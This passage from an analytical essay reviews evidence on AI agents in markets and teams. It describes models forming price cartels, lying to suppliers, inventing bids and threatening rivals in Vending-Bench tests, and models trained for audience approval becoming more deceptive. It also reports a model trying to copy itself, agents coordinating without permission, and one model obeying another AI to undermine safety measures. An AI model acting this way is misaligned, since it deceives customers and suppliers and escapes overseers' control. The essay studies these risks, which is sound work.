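GPT-5.6 Sol likewise beat Opus 5 despite paying $655 in refunds over six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. By ignoring its customers, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game, a small amount compared with the thousands of dollars successful agents earn. Misconduct may still be profitable for a model that lacks other skills, but the best results don't depend on it. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest solo average at $15,515, never lied in these tests.

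In September 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of them colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 cut about a fifth from the prices it had been paying and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

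| Model | Cartels | Deception | Attempts to control a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed them | Lied about refunds | Used control of supplies to dictate prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Joined them, less often | None of the earlier kind found | Threatened price wars |
| Fable 5 | Proposed every cartel in five games | Lied to a supplier | Planned to make a rival dependent |
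| Opus 5 | Took part in all six games | Invented supplier bids, broke 11 truces | None described |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected them about 30 times | Lied to suppliers | None described |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | Quoted real prices | None described |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | None described |

Lying and joining cartels vary separately. Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels but still lied, while Opus 4.8 stopped most of its lying but still joined cartels. A single tendency to compete ruthlessly would not easily produce this pattern. Developers may be able to discourage one kind of misconduct without affecting the other, so a measure of dishonesty may be a poor guide to how much influence a model seeks.

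Anthropic's general tests were also a poor guide to behaviour among rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes an audit in which another model probed Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions. Opus 5 received the best overall alignment scores of any Claude model up to that point, a few days before reports of its conduct in the Arena appeared. Mythos 5 reviewed the assessment at Anthropic's request and recommended acknowledging the audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic plans to add such settings, but until it does, a good score on an audit like this doesn't establish how the model will treat competitors.

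Opus 5 was also much harder to manipulate than Opus 4.8. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Collusion with competitors and resistance to hostile agents thus increased together, as they had declined together between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is suggestive, but Opus 5 was also more capable in general, which could make it both harder to fool and quicker to notice that a cartel would be profitable.

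### Models tuned to win an audience

Training experiments on smaller models can vary one thing at a time, which commercial releases rarely do. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small open language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated the audience and chose the messages it preferred, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the winning ones. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals.

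| Contest | Competitive gain | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6% |

The increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou compared models before and after a known change in training, so their results are stronger evidence of learning than anything from Vending-Bench.

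A small advantage is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a deceptive message beats an honest one in 55% of comparisons, and each round of training makes the model's messages match the mix of winners from the round before. If a share $d$ of messages is deceptive, the next round's share is

$$d^2+2d(1-d)\times 0.55=d+0.1\,d(1-d)$$

The share of deceptive messages rises from 10% to about 23% after ten rounds, again following the replicator equation, applied here to messages instead of animals. Honest messages still win almost half of their contests against deceptive ones, so a developer who looked at only a few contests could easily miss the trend.

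The models learned to deceive, but not to control rivals. They had no way to block another seller, take over its supplies or make it dependent. A persuasive message influences the audience, but training rewarded that influence directly, so the experiment can't show whether models acquire influence that isn't itself rewarded.

It is also unclear how much the rivalry mattered. A lone advertiser could learn to exaggerate in the same way if training rewarded whatever its audience liked. To isolate the effect of competition, an experimenter could train one group of models on whether the audience bought the product and another on whether the audience preferred their product to a rival's. If the second group became more deceptive after the same amount of training, competition would have added to the effect of training models to please an audience.

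Yufei He and colleagues studied behaviour closer to power-seeking in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, also from 2025. They compared models trained mainly to achieve results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human judgements of their answers. In tests for unwanted intermediate goals, the models trained for results pursued such goals more often. In one example, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

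Self-copying could increase a model's power, because a copy can keep running after someone stops the original. But the tests also cover deception, so a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean that a model seeks more power. The models also differed in size, data and developer, so this was not a controlled training experiment. No rivals were involved, so if He and colleagues are right about the cause, training for results can encourage power-seeking without competition. That makes a baseline of agents trained alone even more important.

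Neither study tested the persistence claim. El and Zou could test it by asking their trained models to write messages for a reader who has already decided to buy, since exaggerating to that reader would gain nothing. To test the claim for influence, researchers could adapt the door experiment proposed earlier, replacing the door with a competitor's supplies.

### Cooperative training has its own hazards

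Training agents to work together instead of competing may also carry risks. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated with one another without permission, and the company linked this partly to their training as subordinate agents. A subordinate learns to treat messages from other agents as legitimate instructions and to help those agents finish their work. These habits are useful in an authorised team, but they can also help agents form a group without permission.

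Opus 4.8 provides a milder example. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, ran it through 346 simulated scenarios. From a light inspection of the results, they found only one clear instance of seriously concerning high-stakes behaviour that involved undermining AI safety measures. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions in that instance rather than acting on its own initiative, so an agent that is harmless by itself can still help a more ambitious one.

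The review of Opus 5's assessment cited early internal evidence that the model can pass on claims from the agents it supervises without checking them. An agent that seeks influence could exploit this trust by reporting false results. That would give it some control over what the supervisor tells its users, even if the supervisor doesn't seek influence itself.

Competitive and cooperative training can therefore make each other's hazards worse. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, occasional unprovoked attacks became advantageous once enough animals reliably failed to defend themselves. The Arena results are loosely parallel, in that Fable 5 proposed cartels and Opus 4.8 accepted them. GPT-5.5 always refused, so a would-be organiser would find nobody to recruit in a market of agents like it.

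A shared reward does not remove rivalry between groups. The hiders in hide-and-seek were a team, and they still learned to trap the seekers. A cartel is also a form of cooperation, so training that makes agents better at keeping promises to one another could make cartels more stable, at customers' expense. The effect of cooperative training depends partly on whose interests the shared reward includes. Sellers rewarded for customers' savings as well as their own profits would have less reason to fix prices.

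The danger from excessive trust also grows with the size of the group. Suppose an agent follows instructions from 20 others, each with an independent 1% chance of sending a harmful instruction during a project. The agent then has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one. If it recognises and refuses 90% of harmful instructions, its chance of following at least one falls to about 2%. To do this, the agent has to check who has the authority to give an order, but it doesn't have to control anyone else.
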